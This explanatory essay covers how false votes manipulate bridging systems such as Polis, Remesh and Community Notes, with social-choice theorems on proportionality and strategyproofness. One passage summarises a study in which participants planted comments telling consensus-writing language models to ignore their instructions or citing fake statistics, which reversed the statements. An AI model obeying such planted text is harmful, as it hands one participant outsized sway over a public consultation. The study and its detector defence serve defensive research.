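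Remesh, a platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, usually starts from groups that the organisers define. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes its use with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A statement's score is its lowest approval rate in any group, so approval rates of 90%, 85% and 40% give a score of 0.40. Each side has the same influence however many people it sends. This minimum often favours the same statements as the Polis product, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the two scores track each other closely in Polis data.

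Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, does without groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Viewpoints run from negative to positive along the main line of disagreement, so the last term is positive when rater and note are on the same side. Only the quality term decides whether the public sees a note, and it must reach 0.40. The fitting procedure penalises large quality and leniency terms five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. A note therefore needs support from raters with different viewpoints for its quality term to be high.

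Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), object to relying on a single division into groups. They let every statement *y* divide the participants into those who approve it and those who don't. They score statement *x* on each of these splits and take the average. Let *w* be the share of participants who approve *y*, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the approval rates of *x* among those who approve *y* and those who don't. Blair and colleagues propose two scores for a split:

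- **Pairwise disagreement** is 4 × *wa*₁ × (1 − *w*)*a*₂. Averaged over all splits, it is proportional to the total disagreement among pairs of people who approve *x*, where a pair's disagreement is the share of statements on which the two voted differently.
- **The *p*-mean** is (*wa*₁ᵖ + (1 − *w*)*a*₂ᵖ)^(1/*p*), with *p* no greater than 1. At *p* = 1 it equals the overall approval rate, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower of the two rates, as in Remesh.

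### False votes on the item itself

Suppose everyone in two fixed groups of ten people votes on statements X and Y, and only one statement can make the final list.

| | Approvals in group 1 | Approvals in group 2 | Polis score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 9 | 5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| X, honest votes | 7 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| X, two false rejections in group 1 | 5 | 8 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| X, three false rejections in group 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.4 |

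At least six members of group 1 approve both statements. If two of them prefer Y and falsely reject X, X's Polis score falls from 0.50 to 0.375 and Y takes the lead. A single false rejection would leave X ahead at 0.44. Under the minimum rule, two false rejections produce only a tie, so three people have to lie for Y to lead.

The effect of lying also depends on which group the liars belong to. Two members of group 2 could also defeat X under the Polis formula, but it would take four under the minimum rule, because X starts with more support in that group. A false vote changes the minimum only if it comes from the least favourable group or makes the liar's own group the least favourable.

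The minimum rule isn't always harder to manipulate than the Polis formula, though. If X had 6 approvals in group 1 and 10 in group 2, and Y had 5 and 6, two false rejections of X in group 1 would put Y ahead under the minimum rule. The Polis formula would require four, because X's unanimous support in group 2 would still raise its score.

The liars can also vote "pass" instead of claiming to disagree. Polis includes passes in the number of votes, so a "pass" lowers the score exactly as much as a "disagree". Either tactic helps them only because X and Y compete for a place, as statements did in Collective Constitutional AI.

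In real conversations, so few people vote on each statement that a handful of false votes can matter. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, but only about 79 votes per statement. If those votes came equally from two groups, one false rejection would lower a group's estimated approval by about 2.4 percentage points.

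Early votes can also affect who sees a statement. Polis chooses which statement to show next partly at random, but it favours statements that people have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with only agreement gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with only disagreement. A few early disagree votes can therefore stop Polis from showing a statement to people who would have agreed with it. Gelauff found that a software bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

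Polis data also contain some unintentional false reports, because the software automatically records participants as agreeing with statements they submit. Gelauff used these participants' other votes to predict their views on about 7,000 such statements, and predicted that they disagreed in 18.5% of cases.

In Community Notes, the effect of a false rating depends on the rater's history. If a rater regularly rejects notes from one side, the model can attribute another rejection to viewpoint, and if they reject nearly everything, it can attribute it to low leniency, so in either case the note's quality score falls less. A rejection lowers the score more when the model predicted that the rater would like the note, which gives raters a reason to build a misleading history.

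### False votes on other items

In Polis, a vote usually counts for more in a smaller group. Suppose 59 of the 97 people in a large group and 9 of the 17 people in a small group approve a statement, and then one more person votes on it. The table shows how much the statement's score changes depending on which group the software puts that person in.

| The new person's vote | Placed in the large group | Placed in the small group |
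|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Falls by 1% | Falls by 5% |
| Agree | Rises by 0.65% | Rises by 4.5% |

This person therefore usually has more influence in the small group, whether they want to help the statement or hurt it. But if the small group already approved it unanimously, for example, another approval there would hardly raise its approval rate, and a supporter could help the statement more in a divided large group.

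An example from Blair and colleagues also shows this property. Suppose 60 people approve a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. The minimum approval rate is highest when 42 and 18 of them approve, which is 60% of each group. The Polis product is highest when 30 approve in each group, including everyone in the small one. Because the product favors equal numbers of supporters rather than equal rates of support, each supporter in the small group counts for more.

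To join the small group, a participant has to vote as its members do on the statements that divide the two groups. The participant may lose very little by doing this, because statements that one group likes and the other dislikes score badly under a bridging rule anyway. They can then vote honestly on the statements that could score well, with more influence than before.

Polis can also show participants how to do this. Its fuller display, which organisers can turn off, maps the groups, shows people their own position, and lists the statements that best distinguish each group. A participant needs only seven votes to appear in the analysis. People who have cast few votes would tend to land near the centre, so the software moves them outwards. Someone who has voted on 8 of 128 statements, for example, is moved to four times their original distance from the centre. Participants can't choose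 which statement they see next, which is an obstacle, but the software tends to show the divisive ones early.

Fixed groups prevent this kind of manipulation but allow others. Remesh asks people for demographic information when they join, so a participant could lie about which side they belong to unless the organisers check. Remesh also uses each person's votes and those of others to predict how that person would have voted on statements they did not see. False votes on some statements can therefore distort the predicted votes on others.

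Konya and colleagues worried that when organisers define many groups, a mistaken prediction of low support in one subgroup can exclude a statement that would have united the main sides. They therefore also accepted statements that did well under the Community Notes model. A language model distilled the selected statements into a shorter set, and participants voted on the result. This final vote can catch false support from the earlier stage, but it cannot restore an idea that false opposition has already removed.

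People choose which notes to rate in Community Notes, which makes it easier to build a rating history that misrepresents their viewpoint. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) accept in *Gaming Consensus* that bridging gives some protection, because a large number of fake ratings is not enough on its own. But they point out that the algorithm estimates a rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, and they built an attack that exploits this.

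The version that Wojcik and colleagues describe also gave raters a reason to agree with the expected outcome. The software first gave each note a provisional label. It then dropped raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched those labels, and refitted the model. Together with a similar test for authors, this removed about half of all raters. Only ratings made before a note had a label counted towards the 66%, so people couldn't copy the result. A rater with unusual views could still protect their influence by guessing how others would rate, as in the payment scheme that rewards people for matching someone else's answer. A manipulator could also gain influence with safe ratings and use it on the one note they cared about.

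Pairwise disagreement removes the sudden jump from one group to another, but people still have some motive to lie. Suppose four of ten people approve *x*, and three of those four also approve *y*. The split on *y* then contributes 4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.12 to the average that makes up *x*'s score. If one of the three falsely rejects *y*, *x*'s supporters look more diverse, and the contribution rises to 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 50 statements in the conversation, this raises *x*'s score by only 0.0008. A supporter who falsely rejected many statements could raise the score more, but would damage any of those statements they liked.

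### How firm the groups are

False votes on other items would matter less if the groups hardly changed when the votes did. The score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis. Blair and colleagues measured the size of this variation.

One test used a Polis conversation with 371 statements. Recalculating the scores with Polis's original groups reproduced them almost exactly. The participants were then grouped again, following the Polis method as closely as possible but using all the votes at once instead of updating the groups as votes arrived. This changed the order of about one in nine pairs of statements and moved one statement's score by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

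Another test used approval votes from an experiment during the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of the voters approved, ranked first of twelve candidates under both pairwise disagreement and the *p*-mean, but eleventh under the Polis formula. The data had no missing votes, so the difference comes from the formulas and the grouping. The three scores agreed much more closely on smaller data sets.

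Missing votes make the groups even less reliable. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the French data and checked how well each formula recovered the ranking it had given with complete data. The Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half the votes remained. In the Polis conversations they checked, people had cast a median of 15.5% of possible votes. When they kept few votes and imitated the way Polis selects statements to show, the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the original. Pairwise disagreement and the *p*-mean still recovered their original rankings well. The test compares each formula only with its own complete-data ranking, so it shows how stable the scores are but not whether they are right.

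Gelauff found similar instability in the number of groups. He recalculated it from the final votes in 112 conversations and matched the published number in only 70. He found more groups in 33 of the others and fewer in 9. The numbers differ because Polis starts each update from its previous result, so the order in which votes arrive can affect how people are grouped. Gelauff could not reproduce the published groups from the published data, which don't include the intermediate steps. An organiser who suspects that some votes were false can regroup everyone without those votes, but can't tell exactly which groups Polis would have published if they had never been cast.

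None of these tests involved strategic voters. Blair and colleagues note that their scores treat all disagreement alike, whether it comes from ideology, differing priorities or strategic voting. If changing the order of calculation can move a statement's score by more than half the scale, well-placed false votes could plausibly move it too. The same instability makes the effect of a false vote harder to predict. That would deter a careful manipulator but not a careless one, and either could leave the organisers with worse data.

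### Sheer numbers and small blocs

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, has made the best-known case that bridging resists manipulation. In 2015 Taiwan used Polis to consult taxi drivers, Uber drivers and the public on how to regulate Uber. Participants split into a group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. Tang argues that if organisers mobilise 2,000 people to vote identically, their group doesn't grow on Polis's map of opinions, and the organisers must still persuade the other side.

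This is largely true of attempts to promote a statement. Suppose 6 of the 10 people in one group and 2 of the 10 in another approve a statement. Its Polis score is 0.15. If 1,000 more supporters join the first group, the score rises to 0.25 and can go no higher, because that is the second group's estimated approval. The same 1,000 supporters would raise the overall approval rate from 40% to 99%.

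Community Notes changed its rule partly to gain this protection. An earlier version published a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", and Wojcik and colleagues cite warnings that coordinated raters could abuse it. Under that rule, a note with 8 helpful ratings out of 10 would not have been published, but three more helpful ratings from anyone would have been enough to publish it.

The number of participants still matters in Polis, because each one affects the averages that fill in missing votes and the directions that define the map. If the 1,000 newcomers rejected the statement instead, the first group's approval would fall to almost nothing, which would lower the score. A statement needs support in every group to score well, so opposition from one group is enough to bring its score down.

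That group can be small. The Computational Democracy Project says that Polis's formula is meant to protect against a tyranny of the majority by letting even one small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly. Suppose 200 people form two groups of 96 and one of 8. Everyone in the two large groups approves a statement, and everyone in the small group rejects it. The statement scores 0.098, although 96% of participants approve it. A statement that half of each group approves scores 0.125 and ranks higher.

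This near-veto is valuable if the eight people sincerely object. But the formula gives them the same power if they secretly accept the statement and object only to help a rival statement. The minimum rule is even stricter, giving the statement a score of zero.

The statement's score depends on whether the software gives the eight a group of their own. If it places them in one of the large groups instead, the same votes give the statement a score of 0.91. This is more likely for a small bloc, since three-quarters of the conversations in Gelauff's data had only two groups. To get a separate group, the eight would have to vote like one another and unlike everyone else on many statements. Voting falsely on other statements could help them do this.

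An additional group also lowers every statement's score, because it adds another factor to the product. A statement with 90% approval in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.73 with three. A bloc that splits off can therefore push popular statements below a fixed cut-off without opposing them.

Pairwise disagreement doesn't give small blocs this veto. When everyone votes on everything, a statement's score depends only on its approvers' votes. If one of the 96-person groups approves *y* and everyone else rejects it, the statement with 96% approval scores 0.92 on that split and the one with 50% approval scores 0.25. The eight opponents can do much damage only through statements that set them apart from everyone else. Since each statement has equal weight in the average, they could try to add many such statements. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to remove irrelevant statements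 and suggest giving more weight to substantial ones.

Organisers may catch the cruder campaigns. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that there are several ways to game the platform and that many would be trivial to detect in the data. It does not list them, for fear of starting an arms race, and adds that a large turnout from one camp is welcome and is not gaming. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations he collected because of concerns about the integrity of the votes. He notes that Polis usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who clears it may count as several participants. Two people who vote "pass" on a statement they like would not stand out in such data the way hundreds of identical ballots would.

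## Tests of coordinated misreporting on deployed rating systems

X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, so researchers can test how a bridging algorithm in daily use responds to false ratings. The results matter for AI because Community Notes ratings now influence what language models write.

### Training language models on ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models write notes alongside people, that only people rate the notes, and that developers use the ratings to improve the models. The paper calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The developer would use these predictions to estimate the note's bridging score, and would train the language model to write notes that score highly. These would be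 notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, whereas an ordinary reward model favours responses that win the most comparisons. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, think the system could eventually help align AI with many different viewpoints.

They expect problems even if every rater is honest. A model optimised for high scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or so bland that nobody objects to them. They also want platforms to check that each rater is a distinct person and to limit the influence of accounts that act together. These checks would matter more if ratings shaped a model's general behaviour as well as decisions about individual notes.

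X has since built something similar. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an AI program that wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that X published. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, X's own chatbot, further trained on Community Notes data. The paper describes this training only as drawing on what people had previously found helpful, so it is unclear whether the bridging score itself was the reward.

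Bridging results affect the program in other ways. A second customised version of Grok predicts whether each draft would be published, and the program discards those that seem unlikely to be. Another check compares drafts with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. The program also deletes its own notes if early ratings suggest that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The bridging algorithm needs about five ratings to label a note unhelpful. A few false ratings might therefore lead the program to delete a sound note before the algorithm has labelled it.

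Contributors can influence Grok's writing more directly through Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports 211,850 ratings and suggestions in the first three months. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. These revisions need not change the underlying model, but X's Keith Coleman, quoted in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), described the process as a way to make models smarter too.

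### When many raters lie

Truong and colleagues ran the real Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings because, unlike on X, they could know which notes deserved publication and which raters were lying. Each simulated note had a true quality and a viewpoint, and each rater had a viewpoint and a degree of leniency. Raters rated notes by the formula the algorithm assumes, with some random noise. A note counted as helpful if its true quality was above the publication threshold and its viewpoint was not too extreme in either direction. The main data sets contained 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as on X.

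The algorithm worked well when 2,000 honest raters each rated the same 2,000 notes. It missed 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. But real raters see only a tiny fraction of all notes. With ratings as sparse as on X, Truong and colleagues found that the algorithm missed 30% to 40% of helpful notes under favourable assumptions, and more than 80% if raters varied widely in leniency. The main problem was that helpful notes went unpublished, since the notes the algorithm did publish under favourable assumptions were nearly as good, on average, as those a perfect algorithm would have chosen.

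In one scenario with highly polarised notes, almost 80% of the published notes counted as unhelpful. The simulation classes every strongly one-sided note as unhelpful, even if it is accurate, so few notes there could have qualified as helpful under any algorithm.

Truong and colleagues then added dishonest raters who did not coordinate. They rated poor notes honestly but rated any note good enough to publish as though it were bad. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, every published note was unhelpful. If they lied only about 70% of the time, this result required more than 20% of raters to be dishonest. These percentages are approximate because Truong and colleagues simulated only one data set for each combination of settings.

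The filter drops raters who disagree too often with the algorithm's verdicts, so it should remove those who lie. When liars are rare, most verdicts are correct and the filter catches nearly all the liars. But once liars make up about 12% of raters, they change so many verdicts that their false ratings match the verdicts, and the filter no longer flags them.

The filter's failure cannot be the whole explanation, because Truong and colleagues got much the same results with the filter switched off. The filter seems to offer little protection even when it correctly identifies liars. In tests with coordinated liars, most of the raters it removed were honest.

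The coordinated liars targeted only helpful notes that leaned one way. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed practically every such note, cutting the share of that side's notes that reached the public from about 20% to 1%. Notes on the other side were almost unaffected. If honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

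The lying raters had to share a target but did not need to communicate. Partisans who each decided independently to suppress sound notes from the other side would have the same effect. This affects how realistic the result is, because 20% of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be about 230,000 people. An organiser is unlikely to recruit that many, but that many might misreport out of partisanship.

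Lying is easier in the simulation because its liars always know a note's true quality, which real people often misjudge. But they also have to rate whichever notes the simulation assigns to them, which makes lying harder, whereas real campaigners can seek out the notes they want to suppress. A real campaign against a single note might therefore need far fewer people than in the simulation.

### Promoting a single note

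Selvam and colleagues studied how few ratings it would take to get a particular note published. The team came from Stanford and X, and four of its seven members work on Community Notes. In the attack they describe, a group of accounts first builds rating histories that make its members appear to hold different viewpoints. The accounts then all support the same note, which the algorithm treats as agreement between people who usually disagree. When the researchers added 100 such accounts to a copy of X's real data, the algorithm placed them across much of the range of viewpoints found among real raters.

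The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings each would need to cross the publication threshold. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | If accounts can reach moderate viewpoints | If accounts can reach any viewpoint found among real raters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
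| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the publication threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues emphasise the 10.7% figure, which assumes that the accounts can appear as extreme as any real rater. Their simulated accounts appeared less extreme than that, and the figure for the viewpoints they reached is 7.0%.

The attack could not get notes published that raters had clearly rejected, and it worked best on notes just below the threshold. Some of those notes may deserve publication, since a low score shows only that the algorithm found too little agreement. Still, fewer than ten ratings is very few for a system with more than a million raters. The square-root thresholds for ordinary elections offer little reassurance here, because the outcome depends on how many people rate a particular note, not how many could.

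Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. For each note, the algorithm in effect plots the ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fits a straight line. The note's score is the line's height where the viewpoint is zero. Suppose a note's raters all have viewpoints near −0.5 and rate it 1, meaning helpful. Then someone at −1 rates it 0. A line through these points rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5, and would reach 2 at a viewpoint of zero. The algorithm penalises large values, so the actual increase is much smaller, but the score can still go up.

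The same person would help the note less by rating it "Helpful". A supporter with extreme views may therefore help a note most by lying, even when acting alone, and an honest critic with the same views could help publish a note they dislike. This violates one of Dietrich and List's conditions for preventing manipulation, which is that extra support must never turn acceptance into rejection. Selvam and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because they arise only when a note's existing raters have very similar viewpoints and the new rater is more extreme.

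The researchers estimate that promoting one note with ten accounts would cost $30.50. Each account needs a verified phone number, at $3 a month, and the time to submit ten ratings is worth about 50 cents at California's minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating histories. In the simulation, each account rated 100 other notes, which would add about $50 in total at the same wage. X also requires accounts to be at least six months old. A group could spread these costs by using its accounts on many notes, but that would make the accounts easier to detect.

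### Safeguards and their costs

Selvam and colleagues tested only the core scoring formula. X's full system has further safeguards:

- It looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, and can ignore their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then scores too low must collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the main divide.

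Selvam and colleagues expect the third safeguard to make little difference, because the attack already supplies support from both sides. The other two mainly affect groups that reuse the same accounts, so a group promoting just one note might escape both. But publication attracts new ratings, so honest raters may soon reverse the note's publication.

Most ways of making the attack harder would also hurt honest contributors. Stricter identity checks would exclude some of them and would not stop ten real people who agreed on a plan. Tests to stop automated voting would slow honest contributors down. Requiring a higher score or more ratings would delay good notes, which are most useful while a misleading post is still spreading. Hiding the data would make the attack harder to plan but would also prevent independent researchers from examining the system.

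X adopted a defence based on sampling instead. Contributors may rate any note they like, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. X now calculates a second score using only the ratings it requested, and does not publish the note if this differs too much from the ordinary score. Members of a group can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so the group needs many more accounts to sway the second score. Selvam and colleagues calculate that sampling 1% of raters would require 100 times as many accounts, which would raise their estimate of the cost to about $3,000 a note. That might deter an individual, but not a well-funded political campaign.

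Selvam and colleagues argue that sampling avoids the usual trade-offs, because everyone can still rate freely and notes need not wait longer. Sampling probably still involves both trade-offs to some degree. X needs enough requested ratings to compare the two scores meaningfully, and the scores can differ by chance when the sample is small, so the check may delay or block some good notes. People who seek out notes to rate also have less power to get them published.

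The defence can also only block notes that false ratings have promoted, not restore those that false ratings have pushed below the threshold. Selvam and colleagues calculate that a handful of ratings could often be enough to push a note below it too. X gives published notes a little protection by withdrawing them only after their scores fall slightly below the threshold, in some cases to 0.39.

### Evidence from real campaigns

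Real campaigns have tried to suppress notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), an investigation by Columbia University's Tow Center, describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers. The channel's owner also posted on X, and in March 2025 a note correcting one of those posts, about Jacqueline Kennedy, was published within about three hours. The channel asked its subscribers to rate the note "Not Helpful", and about a day later the note was no longer published. The investigators found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

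The timing suggests that the appeal caused the note's removal but does not prove it. Notes can lose their status simply because more people rate them. It is also unclear how many subscribers were eligible to rate notes, or how many of those who responded to the appeal sincerely thought the note was bad.

Neither simulation closely models this kind of campaign. Truong and colleagues' liars oppose every good note on one side, and Selvam and colleagues' attackers are a small group with carefully prepared histories. A Telegram audience is large and unprepared, and its members may have similar views. If their past ratings reflect those views, a bridging algorithm should discount much of their opposition. An appeal could still succeed against a note barely above the threshold.

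The two studies also cannot show how common successful manipulation is. Truong and colleagues know which raters are lying only because they invented the raters. Selvam and colleagues use real ratings, which may already include false ones, but nobody knows which those are. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published. This would require reliable estimates of which side each note is on, and the algorithm's estimates are often poor.

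For a language model trained on these ratings, widespread suppression of good notes would probably do more harm than occasionally promoting a bad one. X had published about 145,000 notes by January 2025, so one more bad example would make little difference. But if raters consistently suppressed sound corrections of one political side's claims, a model could learn that such corrections are unhelpful. It might then stop writing them, even for posts that no campaign had targeted.

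### Leaderboards and AI-written consensus statements

People can also use false votes to raise an AI model's rank on a public leaderboard, as the earlier example of Chatbot Arena showed. Selvam and colleagues cite two other studies from 2025 as further evidence, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. A developer who copied the style of a highly ranked model could be following the preferences of a few manipulators.

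Some consultations replace the vote count with a language model, which reads people's comments and writes a statement intended to reflect the group's views. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) tested whether one participant could take over this process. They used comments from a British experiment in which small groups discussed questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. In each test, they replaced one of the three to six comments with text designed to sway the model. Some of these texts were commands for the model to ignore its instructions, while others cited fake experts or statistics.

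Three small language models wrote statements from the original comments and from the altered ones. The researchers then checked whether each pair of statements took the same side. All three models were widely vulnerable to the alterations, especially when group opinion was evenly balanced. Texts that read like reasoned instructions were particularly effective.

The design probably overstates the problem in closely divided groups, because each planted text replaced a real opinion. If a group of five is split three to two, replacing one majority opinion with an opposing one reverses the majority, so even a model that counted opinions perfectly would change its statement. The models were also far less capable than the best current ones, which may be better at telling a participant's opinion from an instruction.

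A participant who plants an instruction to the model in a comment may sincerely hold the view they are promoting. They deceive by making the model give their comment more weight than everyone else's. Even if the model ignored every planted instruction, Gibbard's theorem on game forms implies that participants could still have reasons to misreport by exaggerating their views or hiding their second choices.

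Gudiño and colleagues also tested a multi-stage defence. A detector first removes suspicious comments. It caught more than 99% of the planted texts without flagging any real opinions, although all the planted texts were variations on 40 patterns. Another model then reduces each remaining comment to a position and a short list of reasons, so the original wording never reaches the model that writes the statement. Together with extra training for that model, this made the statements much harder to reverse when the group clearly leaned one way. Gudiño and colleagues warn that attackers could learn to evade a known detector, and that the summaries may leave out nuances participants wanted to express.

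## What resistance to misreporting costs in fairness and expressiveness

Most ways of protecting Community Notes would delay some good notes or burden honest contributors. Many voting rules that take away the reward for lying cannot give a minority its share of the result, and most of them ignore how strongly people feel.

### Choosing a list of principles

Suppose nine people must choose three principles for an AI. Five of them approve A, B and C, and the other four approve only D. If the three principles with the most approvals win, the result is A, B and C. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule if people care only about how many of their approved principles win. But the four who approve D get nothing, although they make up more than a third of the group and three principles are chosen. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, uses these ballots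 to show what proportional rules are meant to prevent.

Proportional approval voting would select D. For each person, it awards one point for the first winner they approve of, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on, then picks the set with the most points. A, B and D score 11.5 points, compared with 9.2 for A, B and C.

People can manipulate this rule by hiding their support for popular principles. In another of Peters's examples, three people approve A, B and C, and two approve A, B and D. If everyone is honest, A, B and C beat A, B and D by 8.5 points to 8.2. If one of D's supporters claims to approve only D, A, B and D win with 7.3 points. That supporter now approves of all three winners instead of two. People can gain in the same way under the Nash product rule, as the person who unticked honesty did in the earlier example.

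Peters proves that any proportional rule has this kind of weakness. His theorem covers rules that choose three or more winners from a larger set of options, when the number of people is a multiple of the number of winners. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Proportionality.** Suppose any two ballots are either identical or have nothing in common. If a group is large enough to deserve one place, and its members all approve a single principle and nothing else, that principle wins.
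- **Strategyproofness.** Nobody can gain by leaving approved principles off their ballot. A gain here means keeping every approved winner and adding at least one more.
- **Efficiency.** A principle that nobody approves never wins if enough others have support.

The smallest case has three people, four principles and three places. Suppose person 1 approves A and B, person 2 approves only C, and person 3 approves only D. Proportionality requires C and D to win, which leaves one place for A or B. Say A gets it. Now two ballots change:

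1. Person 2 adds A. The winners must still be A, C and D. D is safe because it is person 3's only choice and nobody else's, and if A or C lost, person 2 could get both by removing A again.
2. Person 1 drops A. B and D must win, because each is now one person's only choice. The last place goes to A or C. If A got it, person 1 would have gained both A and B by hiding their support for A, so C must get it.

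Person 2 now approves A and C but gets only C, much as person 1 approved A and B but got only A. The same two changes therefore work again with other people, and repeating them gives this sequence:

| Round | Person 1 approves | Person 2 approves | Person 3 approves | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B | C | D | A, C, D |
| 1 | B | A, C | D | B, C, D |
| 2 | B | A | C, D | A, B, D |
| 3 | B | A, D | C | A, B, C |
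| 4 | B | D | A, C | B, C, D |
| 5 | B | C, D | A | A, B, D |
| 6 | B | C | A, D | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, B | C | D | B, C, D |

The ballots in round 7 are the same as at the start, but the winners are different. A rule must give one answer for each set of ballots, so no rule can meet the conditions. If B gets the open place at the start, the same argument works with A and B swapped.

Peters published the theorem in 2018 and later added the efficiency condition to repair a gap in the step that extends it to more options. The restriction on the number of people matters for small groups, because a computer search found suitable rules for some other group sizes. A second version of the theorem drops this restriction and covers every panel of at least *k*² people, where *k* is the number of places. It requires slightly more of the rule, because if more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the participants choose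 the same single option and nothing else, that option must get a place. This version would apply to a panel of 1,002, as in Collective Constitutional AI, if the panel chose at least 3 and at most 31 principles. For a list of 95 principles, it would apply only if the panel had at least 9,025 people.

If a rule treats all participants alike, a developer can't remove the conflict between proportionality and resistance to misreporting by letting a popular principle take several places so that training uses it more often. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) proves this, then considers a much weaker protection that covers only people who approve none of the winners. Almost all the common rules fail to provide even that. One exception is the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which aims to give as many people as possible at least one winner they approve.

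The trade-off seems gradual in practice. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes measurements of how often at least one voter could gain by lying. Rules closer to picking the most-approved options were less open to manipulation than proportional rules, and rules that give small groups more than their proportional share were the most open.

### Dividing influence between principles

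If the public instead decides how often training uses each principle, as in the earlier Nash product rule example, a small group can get a small share of training rather than compete for a whole place. A person's benefit is again the total share of training spent on principles they approve.

*Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) proves that even here no rule can be strategyproof, efficient and minimally fair at once if there are at least four options and six people. Efficiency means no other division would benefit someone without hurting anyone else. Minimal fairness means everyone gets something, however little.

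A later presentation of the work, by Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), includes a short proof for five people. It assumes in addition that the rule treats all people alike and all options alike. The proof can be told with these ballots:

| Person | Real approvals | Reported after person 5 lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | Honesty |
| 2 | Honesty, brevity | Honesty, brevity |
| 3 | Honesty, humour | Honesty, humour |
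| 4 | Privacy, brevity | Privacy, brevity |
| 5 | Honesty, privacy | Privacy, humour |

If everyone is honest, privacy and brevity have matching support, so they must get equal shares. Person 4 approves only these two values, so fairness requires both shares to be above zero. Since Person 5 doesn't approve brevity, less than 100% goes to values Person 5 approves.

After the lie, brevity and humour have matching support and must get equal shares. If those shares were above zero, the developer could move brevity's share to honesty and humour's share to privacy. According to the ballots, person 1 would gain and nobody would lose. An efficient rule must therefore divide everything between honesty and privacy. Person 5 really approves of both, so the lie raises their benefit to 100%.

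The proof of the full theorem does not assume equal treatment, but it uses 386 profiles that a computer found. The theorem holds even if the rule only has to prevent lies that give the liar 100%, as this lie does.

Any two of the three properties are compatible. Suppose the ballots in the right-hand column are everyone's real views. Three rules then divide the training as follows:

| Rule | Division | Benefit to persons 1 to 5 | Property it lacks |
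|---|---|---|---|
| Most-approved principle takes everything | Honesty 100% | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | Minimal fairness |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | Honesty 60%, privacy 20%, brevity 10%, humour 10% | 60%, 70%, 70%, 30%, 30% | Efficiency |
| Nash product rule | Honesty 60%, privacy 40% | 60%, 60%, 60%, 40%, 40% | Strategyproofness |

The conditional utilitarian rule gives each person control of an equal share of the total. It assigns each person's share to whichever of their approved principles has the most approvals overall, splitting the share if there is a tie. Approving a principle can attract other people's shares to it, so people don't benefit from hiding an approval. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, describe the rule as a variant of random dictatorship that gives any like-minded group influence in proportion to its size.

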